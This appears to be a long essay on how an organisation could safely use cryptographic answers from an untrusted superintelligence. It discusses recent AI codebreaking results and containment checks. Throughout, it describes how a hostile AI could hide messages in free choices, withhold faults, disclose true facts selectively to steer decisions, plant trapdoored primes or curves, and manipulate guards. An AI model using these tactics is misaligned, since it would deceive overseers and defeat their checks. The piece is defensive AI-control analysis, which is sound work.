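| For signing a supplier's updates | run any program on its customers' computers | only for signing a particular file, after which the key is retired |

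### The message is a second input

The AI cannot choose the digits of p, but it might have written the message that p unlocks. The decrypted message is therefore a second input, and the organisation has to decide separately whether it is safe.

The organisation should first ask who wrote the message. A working key does not show this, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. An accomplice of the AI could encrypt a long letter with the organisation's public key and slip it in among the old files. The AI would then supply the one correct p, and staff would read a letter in which the AI had chosen thousands of bits, even though it had only one bit of free choice over the key.

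An authentication tag doesn't help if the AI has recovered the key that produces the tags, because it can then produce valid tags itself. Physical custody is better evidence. If the archive has been on a disc in a locked room since before anyone built the AI, the AI cannot have written it. The authorship of the rival state's messages is much less certain, since they may be only a week old. The rival's officials may use AI systems to draft them, and one of those could be a copy of the AI that supplied the key.

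The organisation must also consider which program will open the message. Old office documents can contain small programs that run when the document opens, and old video players have bugs that a specially made file can exploit. A plain text viewer on a computer with no network connection is much safer. If a file needs more complicated software, staff can open it on a machine they erase afterwards.

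Finally, the organisation must decide who will read the message. If a former employee wrote it 20 years ago, it may contain errors or secrets, but nobody designed it to manipulate today's reader. If the AI could have written it, the precautions against reading the AI's explanations also apply to the message.

### Choosing which true answers to give

The AI can influence people even when it had no part in writing the messages. Suppose the government has intercepted 500 genuine messages, each encrypted with a different key. Most are routine, but 25 of them, read alone, suggest that the rival is about to attack. The AI supplies the correct keys to those 25 and fails to find the rest.

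An official who believes that the AI simply found some keys easier to recover than others will treat the 25 messages as a random sample. If only 25 of the 500 messages were alarming, the chance of drawing exactly those at random would be about one in 10⁴², so this official will conclude that a large share of the 500 must be alarming, and may recommend war. Another official who reads the same true messages but assumes that the AI selected them can conclude only that at least 25 are alarming.

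The AI could have more influence if it also proposed the questions. If a laboratory asks which of 1,000 open problems to attempt first, the AI can choose the one whose solution would most help its own aims, and then solve it honestly. People should therefore write the list of questions themselves. The government could also treat its 500 keys as a single all-or-nothing batch.

### When silence reveals bad news

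The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that if a sender can hide evidence but not forge it, a sceptical receiver can often work out what the sender is hiding.

Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 10, and each score is equally common. Sellers can show or hide the certificate, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every seller hid the certificate, buyers would expect 5.5, so sellers with scores of 6 or more would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect a hidden score to be between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average hidden score would then be 2, so sellers with 3 would follow, and then those with 2. In the end, only cars with a score of 1 have hidden certificates, and buyers assume that any hidden score is a 1.

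This depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. Suppose instead that half the cars have never been inspected and that their sellers can't prove this. A seller who shows no certificate may now simply not have one. Sellers whose cars scored 1 to 4 keep quiet, and buyers pay for any car sold without showing a certificate as though its score were about 4.6. A seller whose car scored 1 gets the price of a much better car, because buyers can't distinguish it from one that was never inspected.

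An untrusted superintelligence can hide in the same way. Suppose an organisation is choosing between two programs to protect its network and asks the AI for an input that makes either program fail, or a proof that no such input exists. The AI sends 12 inputs that break the first program and nothing about the second. The checker confirms all 12. The organisation's staff don't know what the AI can prove or which program it prefers. If they knew that it could settle the question and wanted them to choose the second program, they could infer from its silence that the second program has a fault, because it would have sent a proof if the program were sound. Without that knowledge, they might reasonably choose the second program because it has no known faults, even though the AI may have found a worse fault in it and withheld it.

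People could treat every silence as a sign of a fault, which would be the safe choice here. They would then have to reject the second program even if the AI had honestly failed to find either a fault or a proof. If the AI wanted them to reject a good program, it could make them do so just by saying nothing.

### A prosecutor who never lies

A receiver who knows exactly how a sender selects evidence can still be influenced by it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how strong this influence can be in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

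The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge also knows how he designed the investigation.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

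Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees such a result, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty, even though the prosecutor has not lied and her own reasoning is correct.

The investigation benefits the prosecutor but not the judge. If the judge acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70 cases.

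The calculation also suggests two defences. One is to raise the standard of proof. Over many cases, the judge's estimates of guilt must average 30%, so if she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, she can convict at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third, of all defendants. The other is to avoid decisions that change abruptly at a threshold. If she set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever investigation the prosecutor designed, so he would gain nothing by biasing it.

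A hostile AI is harder to deal with than the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. They assume that the sender cannot conceal a result and that the receiver knows how the sender produced it, but the AI can withhold answers, and nobody knows its rule for choosing them. The judge does no worse on average than if she had ignored the prosecutor, but someone who misjudges the AI's rule has no such guarantee.

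In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an economist new to AI alignment asked how the model applies to persuasive AI. A reply said that a person who cares about only one question can list the relevant possibilities, but that listing every possible state of the world is usually impossible in practice. This also limits the two defences, because a minister deciding whether to go to war has no agreed starting probability like the judge's 30%.

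### Primes with a hidden shortcut

In the cases so far, either only one answer was correct or the AI chose which true facts to reveal. The AI has much more freedom when people ask it for something new that only has to pass a list of tests.

Suppose the organisation wants a public prime p for a new system based on discrete logarithms. Many users can share p, and the system is secure only if nobody can compute logarithms modulo p. The organisation asks the AI for a 1,024-bit prime for which p − 1 has a 160-bit prime factor, as a common signature standard once recommended. A checker can confirm that the AI's answer meets this specification. But more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes meet it, and the AI might choose one for which it knows a shortcut for computing logarithms.

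Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) built such a prime and used the shortcut in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*. The number field sieve, the usual attack, works with two polynomials that are both zero, modulo the prime, at the same value of x. It runs much faster if their coefficients are unusually small. For an ordinary prime, nobody knows how to find a pair with such small coefficients, and there probably isn't one. But someone who wants a weak prime can pick the polynomials first and calculate the prime from them.

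A toy version uses the polynomials x² + 1 and 5x − 8. The second is zero when x = 8/5, and substituting that into the first gives (8² + 5²)/5², whose numerator is the prime, 89. Both polynomials are zero modulo 89 at x = 55, because 55² + 1 = 34 × 89 and 5 × 55 − 8 = 3 × 89. The designer publishes 89 and keeps the polynomials secret. Anyone could recover them from a prime this small, but the search is infeasible at full size.

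The researchers chose a polynomial of degree six from a set of slightly more than 2⁸⁰. Testing the whole set would take longer than attacking the 160-bit part of the system directly, so an outsider gains nothing by looking for the trapdoor. Building the prime took 12 core-hours, and exploiting its trapdoor took about 400 core-years over two months on academic machines. They could then compute any individual logarithm in 80 minutes. Another team had recently needed about 5,000 core-years for an ordinary prime of only 768 bits.

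Their prime looks random and passes every standard test, and they write that detecting the trapdoor "seems out of reach". They also searched more than two million primes from public encryption keys and internet servers for carelessly hidden trapdoors. They found only a few primes whose special form was already obvious, but the search would have missed a well-hidden trapdoor.

A longer prime helps against this shortcut. The researchers estimate that a 2,048-bit prime with the same kind of trapdoor would take about 6.4 billion core-years to exploit. But that estimate covers only the best published trapdoor, and a superintelligence might know a better one.

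Experts have underestimated this danger before. At a conference panel in 1992, most participants thought an undetectable trapdoor would be hard to construct. The official standard suggested but did not require publishing a random seed from which anyone could regenerate the prime, and most users never did. In 2015, 37% of the million most popular websites supported the same 1,024-bit prime, built into the Apache web server with no seed.

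### A generator with a skeleton key

In 2006, the US standards agency NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method for producing random-looking numbers. Its security depends on two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* how anyone who knows a secret number relating these points can predict everything the generator will produce.

The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. To produce an output, it multiplies the point Q by s and publishes all but 16 bits of the result. To get the next state, it multiplies the point P by s and keeps the result secret. Normally nobody can work out s from the output. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P is d times Q. An eavesdropper with d can fill in the missing bits by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying the completed output by d then gives d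 × s × Q, which equals s × P, the next state.

The same trick works with powers and remainders, which are easier to calculate by hand. Let Q be 5 and the secret d be 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Then P is 5³, which leaves 10. If the state is 4, the output is 5⁴, which leaves 4, and the next state is 10⁴, which leaves 18. An eavesdropper who knows d can find that next state by cubing the output, because 4³ is 64, which also leaves 18.

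The points in the standard came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q came from. A colleague replied that it was in essence a public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked a proposal to generate it openly. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept the generator in its standard and let users choose their own points, but would not certify products that used them.

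Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d for the standard points. To test the attack, researchers replaced the points in several software libraries with their own. Using data that an encrypted web connection sends openly, a cluster of 16 processors then recovered the generator's state in one version of RSA Security's library in about two seconds, and in another version in about an hour. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make Dual EC the default. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC after leaked documents pointed to a deliberate back door.

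The network company Juniper used Dual EC with its own points. As Fried and colleagues recount, Juniper announced in December 2015 that an intruder had replaced one of the points in its source code. The program still ran and its output still looked random, but the intruder may have been able to predict that output.

### Rules that leave room for choice

Standards bodies try to prevent such tricks by deriving their parameters from a fixed rule, such as a published calculation that starts from the digits of π. Numbers from such innocent-looking sources are called "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. They are reassuring only if whoever wrote the rule had few rules to choose from.

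*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), better known as BADA55, tested how much choice remains in selecting an elliptic curve for a standard. Standards exclude the many curves with known weaknesses. In the study's scenario, only the attacker knows of a further weakness, which affects a small fraction of the curves that pass the public tests. The attacker tries many curves and proposes a weak one as a standard.

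This is easy if users demand no explanation. The researchers looked for a curve with the digits BADA55 in one coefficient when written in base 16, using this conspicuous pattern as a stand-in for a secret weakness. After 1,131 steps and 78 minutes on a single processor core, they found one that passed every public test they applied.

A rule based on an innocent constant makes the attacker's task harder but not impossible. The attacker can start from π, e or cos(1), take the reciprocal, change the hash function or arrange the digits differently, and defend each choice as natural. Researchers found that plausible variations on the German Brainpool group's published procedure gave them more than a million curves to choose from. That is about 20 bits of free choice, enough for an attacker to aim for a weakness that affects only one curve in a million.

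*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the general formula. If a fraction ε of curves is weak and the attacker can choose from N curves, the chance that at least one of them is weak is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is about Nε when Nε is small. If ε is one in a million, an honest designer who picks a single curve at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a weak one. An attacker with a million curves has a 63% chance of finding a weak one, and with five million the chance is over 99%.

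A rule also protects nobody if users don't check that the designer followed it. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) ran the procedure in the 2005 Brainpool standard and found that it did not produce any of the standard's curves below 512 bits. A later document contained a different procedure that did produce them. There is no evidence of sabotage, and the mismatch may have come from a needlessly complicated method. But apparently nobody had tried to reproduce the curves from the original standard.

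### Solutions to your own problems

These cases suggest accepting an untrusted superintelligence's solutions to your own problem instances, but not parameters it chose. You can check whether a number is a factor of N with one division. But a prime is secure only if nobody has a shortcut for breaking the encryption that uses it, and a checker can test only for known shortcuts.

The organisation rarely needs an AI to choose parameters. A laptop can generate a suitable prime from coin tosses in seconds or minutes. If other people have to trust the prime, several parties can contribute random numbers to a seed, then publish the seed and the procedure they agreed on beforehand. Each party should commit to a number before seeing the others', so that nobody can manipulate the seed by going last.

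The AI could still help test parameters that people chose. For example, the organisation could ask it whether a widely used prime has a hidden shortcut of the kind that Fried and colleagues built. If the AI sends a suitable pair of polynomials, a short program can confirm that they share a root modulo the prime and that their coefficients are small enough. The program can then delete the polynomials and turn on a warning lamp. If the AI sends nothing, the prime could still be unsafe.

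The organisation also has to make sure that an instance is its own. If the AI designed the system that produced N, or suggested which number to factor, it may have made its choice then.

### Whether an honest source would do the same harm

Many of these dangers arguably have little to do with the AI. A stolen signing key is just as harmful when an honest mathematician or a quantum computer recovers it. Christiano's lethal cancer cures are similar, since an honest search could also find them.

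This reply is right about the three keys, because an honest source would supply the same numbers. Whoever asked for the keys is responsible for how they are used. If a government would refuse to hold a supplier's signing key that its own mathematicians had found, it should also refuse the key from the AI. The one remaining difference is that the AI, unlike an honest source, might be looking for a way to misuse its own copy.

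The reply fails for parameters such as elliptic curves. If one curve in a million is weak, an honest source picking at random will almost never supply a weak one, but a hostile AI that knows the weakness can do so every time. Curves from both sources pass the same tests, so the difference in risk comes entirely from who chose them.

An AI that gives only correct keys can still serve its aims by choosing which ones to give. Suppose the organisation asks for the keys to 1,000 of its archives, of which 990 would be useful to open and ten contain something harmful. An honest source that could find every key would supply all 1,000, and the organisation might accept the ten harmful archives for the sake of the rest. A hostile AI could supply only the keys to the ten harmful archives. This would do no more harm than the honest source would, because the AI cannot add harmful archives, but the organisation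 would get none of the benefits that made the risk worth taking. It should therefore request keys only to archives that it would be willing to open even if it received no others.

Even that is not enough if the harm depends on which archives are opened together. One archive might contain an accusation against an employee and another the evidence that cleared her. An honest source would open both, but the AI could choose to open only the first. The organisation might have judged each archive safe to open alone when it made its list, so archives that people need to read together should share a batch that opens completely or not at all.

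## A key, a method for finding keys, and a claim that one exists

The organisation with the lost archive wants a single key. An AI that can find that key might also offer its method, which would open every archive protected the same way, or only claim that such a method exists. In 2026, AI systems gave people particular keys, methods for finding keys, and claims that nobody could test.

Nobody treated these systems as hostile. Researchers ran the programs and read the reports that the models wrote, and urged the models to continue when they gave up. The results are evidence of how easily outsiders can check each kind of answer, but not much evidence of what a hostile system would do with the same freedom.

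### A signing key with 524,288 versions

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a standard when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis used the attack to recover keys for HAWK-256, a small version that HAWK's designers provided as a target for attackers, in a few hours on one server. The released program is expected to take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026).

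A HAWK private key is essentially a two-by-two table. In a toy version with ordinary whole numbers, the rows might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key lists the products of the columns: 2² + 1² = 5 for the first column with itself, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the first with the second, and 1² + 1² = 2 for the second with itself. An attacker has to find a table that gives 5, 3 and 2.

Swapping the two rows, or reversing every sign in a row, leaves those three numbers unchanged. The toy key therefore has eight equally good versions. In HAWK-256, each entry is a list of 256 numbers, and each row has 512 possible rotations instead of two possible signs. So 2 × 512², or 524,288, tables match the public key, and any of them can sign messages. An AI that supplied such a key could send 19 bits of its own by choosing among them.

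A program can remove this choice by generating the other 524,287 tables from any one of them, sorting the full set and keeping the first. This is easier than finding the smallest private exponent in RSA, because the rotations are the same for every key and the program needs no secret to apply them.

Anthropic's program checks a recovered key by signing a message and testing the signature with NIST's reference software. A more direct check is to multiply the columns and see whether the result exactly matches the public key. Neither check requires knowing the original key. The attack doesn't recover the 96-byte seed that the owner used to generate the original key.

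The release includes two public keys that Anthropic says it attacked successfully. A sceptic who suspects that the company already knew the private halves can generate a new key pair, run the program on the public half and see whether it finds a private key that works.

### Five numbers from 1997

An internal Claude model recovered a different kind of secret in October 2026. Many secure websites depend on elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. A 160-bit number called a seed determines each curve, and the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. People worried that the agency had picked them to produce curves with a hidden weakness.

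Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a sentence similar to "Jerry deserves a raise", but had lost the exact wording. After his death, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 for the inputs behind five of the seeds, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model found in less than half an hour that the seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C programming language, and not from a sentence. Someone had started the generator with the time on a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

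Anyone can check this by starting lrand48 at the published time, counting to the right candidate and comparing all 160 bits. According to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, the researchers published their code along with the start times and candidate numbers. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and the model's scanner tried 34 combinations of generators. Even with 4,096 candidates for each start, that gives only about 2⁴² possible seeds, so the chance that a wrong explanation matches a given 160-bit seed by coincidence is about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

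The answer is unique only because its form is so restricted. If any program that printed the seed counted as an explanation, there would be infinitely many, including one that contained the seed. Asking for a sentence without limiting its length would also have been risky. There are about 2³⁰⁰ sensible 200-letter texts in English, so roughly 2¹⁴⁰ of them should hash to any given 160-bit seed. No human can find one, but a superintelligence that could reverse the hash function might supply a false confession in Solinas's name that hashes to the seed, and the checker would accept it.

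The bounty also shows that a fixed checker can be too strict. A program that accepted only sentences with the right hash would have rejected the true answer, because everyone had misunderstood how Solinas made the seeds. Valsorda, as a human judge, could recognise a better explanation than the one he had asked for. An organisation that wants people to judge an untrusted superintelligence's answers this way has to let them read explanations the superintelligence wrote.

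Reproducing the seeds does not prove that the curves are safe. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn’t discovered* reported that Claude had found "no weaknesses", but Claude had only traced the seeds. Someone who wanted a weak curve could have started the generator at many different times and kept the run they liked, much as other designers could have rigged curves derived from π. Choosing the starting second within a year gives about 25 bits of freedom. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* also reports that the NSA's software skipped some valid candidates for unknown reasons, whereas news.at reports that it always took the first valid one. Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. Valsorda had already argued that it was unlikely, because 25 years of public research would probably have uncovered any weakness common enough to find by trying seeds.

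### A letter from 1809

The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter from one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours, and the letter gave the positions of French and allied troops. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, verified the solution, according to TechRadar.

A cipher of that period has no authentication tag, so unless a plain copy survives, people judge a solution by whether it makes sense. Making sense is good evidence for most of a letter longer than the unicity distance, but weaker evidence for individual words. Suppose the cipher has a separate symbol for each town, and one of these symbols appears only once. "Two regiments at Linz" and "two regiments at Passau" would both make sense, so a dishonest codebreaker could choose the town.

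A second letter in the same cipher would help, because the solver would have to read it using the meanings already assigned to the symbols. A historian could also compare the troop positions with other records. The choice of town matters little in a letter more than two centuries old, but in a message intercepted last week it could decide where an army goes.

### From one key to every key

HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the attack, because the method that broke a practice key also weakens every other HAWK key, including the larger sizes intended for real use. The broken practice key alone would not have been enough reason to withdraw it.

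The method searches for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The search gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Two human researchers, van Gent and Pulles, had already shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain hidden symmetry of the key's lattice could search a lattice with half as many dimensions, but they did not find such a symmetry. Mythos found a way to compute one from the public key.

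For HAWK-256, the program builds a 256-dimensional lattice from the public key. This lattice has 258 shortest vectors, and a test for odd and even numbers picks out the two that encode the symmetry. The program then uses the symmetry to build another lattice, whose shortest vectors give a working private key. The hardest part is a search in 129 dimensions, whereas the original key's lattice has 512.

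| Target | Best earlier attack | New attack | Has anyone run it in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | about 2⁶⁴ steps | about 2³⁸ steps | yes |
| HAWK-512 | about 2¹⁵⁰ gates | at most 2¹⁰⁸ gates | no |
| HAWK-1024 | about 2²⁸⁸ gates | at most 2¹⁸² gates | no |
| 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices | about 2⁸⁶ steps | under an hour on a desktop computer | yes |
| 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 | about 2⁹⁹ encryptions | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ encryptions | no |

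A method in the form of a working program is easy to test. A sceptic could try the HAWK-256 program on 50 new keys, which would take about eight days on one such server. If the program failed on 6% of keys or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of recovering all 50. On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green likewise wrote that the attackers can just send people the code and let them see that it recovers keys.

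The attack on AES is much harder to judge. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* starts from a 2013 attack that guesses nine bytes of key material and uses each guess to compute a fingerprint of the encrypted data. The attack looks up the fingerprint in a huge precomputed table, and a match suggests that the guess is right. Mythos found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of the nine bytes, so the attacker has to guess only eight, which means 256 times fewer guesses.

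At first, the new fingerprint took so long to compute that the attack was no faster than the old one. The model then reduced the work per table entry from about 2¹⁹ lookups to 2⁸·⁶. The complete attack should now be 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how one counts the work. It is still impractical because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

Nasr and Carlini therefore tested it in parts. They ran the whole method on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key, timed individual steps on real seven-round AES, and used a Lean proof to help show that wrong guesses rarely match. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) also describes a test that recovered 50 out of 50 planted keys. It skipped the two parts that are too large to run by starting with the right table entry and the rare pair of messages, both of which a real attacker would have to find.

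These tests make the result credible but don't confirm how much computation the full attack would take. Mythos needed about a week to find the attack, and two researchers who don't specialize in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Specialists might have been quicker. The HAWK program needed far less checking because it either produces a valid key or doesn't.

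A method that passes every test can still take many forms. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a collection of cryptographic schemes for AI models to break, includes a cipher called FEAL-4. One Claude model recalled the standard attack from the research literature and used it. Another also recalled it, but instead wrote the cipher as a set of equations and ran a general-purpose solver on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also used the solver approach. Both approaches break the cipher, so someone who asked only for a working attack would have to accept either. Many different programs could implement each approach, and they could include instructions that have nothing to do with FEAL-4.

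An untrusted superintelligence's method for factoring would therefore be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer. The organisation could run it inside the box and let only a 128-byte answer reach the receiver. The program could then do no more than the AI, which can already send p or refuse. But the organisation would get only the keys and would not learn how the method works.

People have to read about the method to understand it. Anthropic (2026) published an account of how Mythos reached the idea behind the AES attack. The model rewrote this account from its own working, and humans edited only the abstract. Such an account is useful only if readers can trust the model that wrote it.

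A method is also much harder to limit to a particular use. The prime p opens one archive, but a fast factoring method would open the archives of everyone who still uses RSA keys of that size. The method's owners could promise to use it only once, but they would have to guard every copy for as long as those keys protected anything sensitive.

The AES work also shows that a model's failure to find an answer can reveal little about what it is able to find. Mythos at first insisted that AES was too well studied to attack, and reported that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to look for new ideas, and within days it had one. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, but if people can't tell whether a cooperative system has reached its limit, they will find it even harder with a hostile one.

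### A rumour that 617 digits could have settled

In late November 2026 many people came to believe that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. On Friday 27 November Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough in the theory of codebreaking was coming, though it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Weis, the co-author of the HAWK attack, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Many readers took this as a hint, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Weis then said the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not announcing anything.

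Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Metz reports that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the rumours. On the evening of Monday 30 November the company published four papers on a different kind of encryption, and none of them broke RSA.

Anyone who had really broken RSA could have proved it in one short post. RSA-2048, the longest of RSA Security's challenge numbers, has 617 digits, and nobody has published its factors. If someone posted two primes whose product is that number, anyone could check the multiplication within minutes. As with Eric Lu's factor of RSA-260, the post would reveal almost nothing about the method.

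It matters that other people chose the number, because anybody can multiply two primes and then pretend to have factored the result. RSA Security said it had destroyed its record of the factors, but a suspicious reader might wonder whether a copy had survived. Sceptics can avoid that doubt by making new numbers of their own, used for nothing else, and publishing only the products. If ten of them did this and the laboratory returned all ten pairs of factors within a week, a leak would be very unlikely to explain it. The laboratory could reply to each sceptic privately, so that the public learned only that ten respected people were satisfied.

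Such a demonstration shows that the laboratory can find the factors, but not how much computation it needed, because the factors look the same whether they took a minute on a laptop or a month on every computer the laboratory owns. By announcing success, the laboratory would also reveal to rivals that a method exists and is worth looking for. It might accept that to persuade banks and governments to replace their keys quickly.

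Refuting the rumour is not as simple. Nobody posted the factors of RSA-2048 that weekend, but a laboratory that had them could have kept quiet. The joint announcement by OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 December leaves a similar doubt, because it gave no details of the weaknesses their models had found. The companies could prove that the weaknesses are practical by recovering keys that outsiders made for the purpose, but they could not do this if the weaknesses are only theoretical.

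### An attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits

The main result Anthropic published on 30 November was purely theoretical. It is a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, which means it is faster once the problems are large enough. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, it is "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at the sizes people use.

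An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the old method takes 2⁰·³ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁺⁰·¹ⁿ. At size 1,000, the old method takes 2³⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹¹⁰⁰. At size 5,000, both take 2¹⁵⁰⁰ steps. The new method is faster only above that size, where both take too many steps to be of any use.

Three outside researchers told NPR that the real attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

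No challenge number can test an attack like this, because the machine needed to recover the key cannot exist. A smaller example would not help as HAWK-256 did, because the new method is slower than the old ones at small sizes. Even a successful run would show only that the method gives correct answers, while the claim is about speed. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports a broader point from Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, that such findings are hard to verify when the machines they target do not exist.

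People therefore had to read the papers. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group had 21 members, and Anthropic had shown drafts to several of them. The group agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. It expected others to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

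This advice affects governments and companies worldwide, and it depends on expert judgement of mathematics that an AI produced. Anthropic says the other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. If a hostile superintelligence had written all four papers, it could have steered people towards the scheme it knew how to break by choosing which theorems to present, even if every theorem was true.

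A Lean proof that the algorithm solves every problem of size n within a stated number of steps could remove part of that risk. But the proof would establish only that bound, and people could not tell from it whether the AI had withheld a faster attack.

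## Which other tasks meet the conditions

Recovering a key is an unusual request because people know exactly what they want and can confirm that they have it with a page of code. The table shows whether twelve other requests meet the same four conditions.

Uniqueness depends on having a checker. So where no program can confirm what people really want to know, the last column lists the missing check, although such tasks usually have many possible answers too.

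| Task | One accepted answer? | Can a program check it? | No free text? | Bounded use? | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm within a fixed range | yes | yes | yes | depends on what the key opens | none, if the use is bounded |
| Whether a stated theorem is true, shown by a lamp | yes | yes | yes | yes, if people have planned for each result | none |
| Best value in a fully specified optimisation problem | yes | yes, if the certificate is short enough | yes | usually | none, or the check |
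| Satisfying assignment or schedule | no | yes | yes | often | uniqueness |
| Proof passed on in full | no | yes | no, if people study it | rarely | uniqueness |
| Program with a formal specification | no | only what the specification covers | yes, if nobody reads the code | rarely | uniqueness |
| Best of 1,000 vaccine candidates that people designed | no, but at most 1,000 | no, only by experiment | yes | yes, a planned trial | check |
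| New molecule | no | no, only by experiment | yes, if the AI sends only a formula | rarely | check |
| Machine design | no | only the stated requirements | no, engineers study it | rarely | uniqueness |
| Scientific theory | no | only its predictions | no | no | uniqueness |
| Strategic advice | no | no | no | no | check |
| Proposal for aligning AI | no | no | no | no | check |

### A best value with a certificate

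Discrete logarithms and theorem verdicts meet the conditions in much the same way as the factors of N. Optimisation problems are less obvious candidates because they often have several best solutions. But each problem has only one best value, and the AI can sometimes prove what it is.

Suppose a workshop earns £3 on each stool and £2 on each shelf. Each item takes an hour, and the workshop has four hours and enough wood for three stools. Making three stools and one shelf earns £11. To show that no plan earns more, the AI sends two multipliers, 2 for the time limit and 1 for the wood limit. Multiplying the time limit by 2 gives 2 × stools + 2 × shelves ≤ 8, and multiplying the wood limit by 1 gives stools ≤ 3. Adding these gives 3 × stools + 2 × shelves ≤ 11, and the left-hand side is the profit in pounds.

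The checker confirms the plan and the multipliers, releases the number 11 and deletes the rest. The workshop's owner can then compare the current plan's earnings with the maximum. If the owner also wants the best plan, the answer may no longer be unique. For example, if stools and shelves both earned £2, four plans would earn the maximum of £8, and the AI could choose among them.

A short certificate of this kind exists whenever the quantities can vary continuously and all the limits are linear. For problems built from yes-or-no decisions, such as finding the shortest route through 1,000 cities, nobody knows of a certificate that is always short. The AI might find the best value but have no proof short enough for a checker to read in full.

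### Valid answers that leave a choice

Schedules are easy to check, but the choice among valid ones can matter a great deal. Suppose seven guards take one night each to cover a week at the AI's building. There are 5,040 possible rotas, which gives the AI about 12 bits of free choice. It could put the guard it considers easiest to manipulate on duty the night an engineer opens the box. If any guard can work any night, the organisation can remove the AI's influence by shuffling the names afterwards. If the guards have different days off, a shuffle may break the rota, and the organisation needs one of the other methods of forcing a single answer.

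A proof passed on in full leaves much more room for a hidden message. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. If a hostile AI wrote a proof that long and could choose freely between two options on each line, it could hide about 1.6 million characters of text in it, enough for several novels.

### Programs that come with proofs

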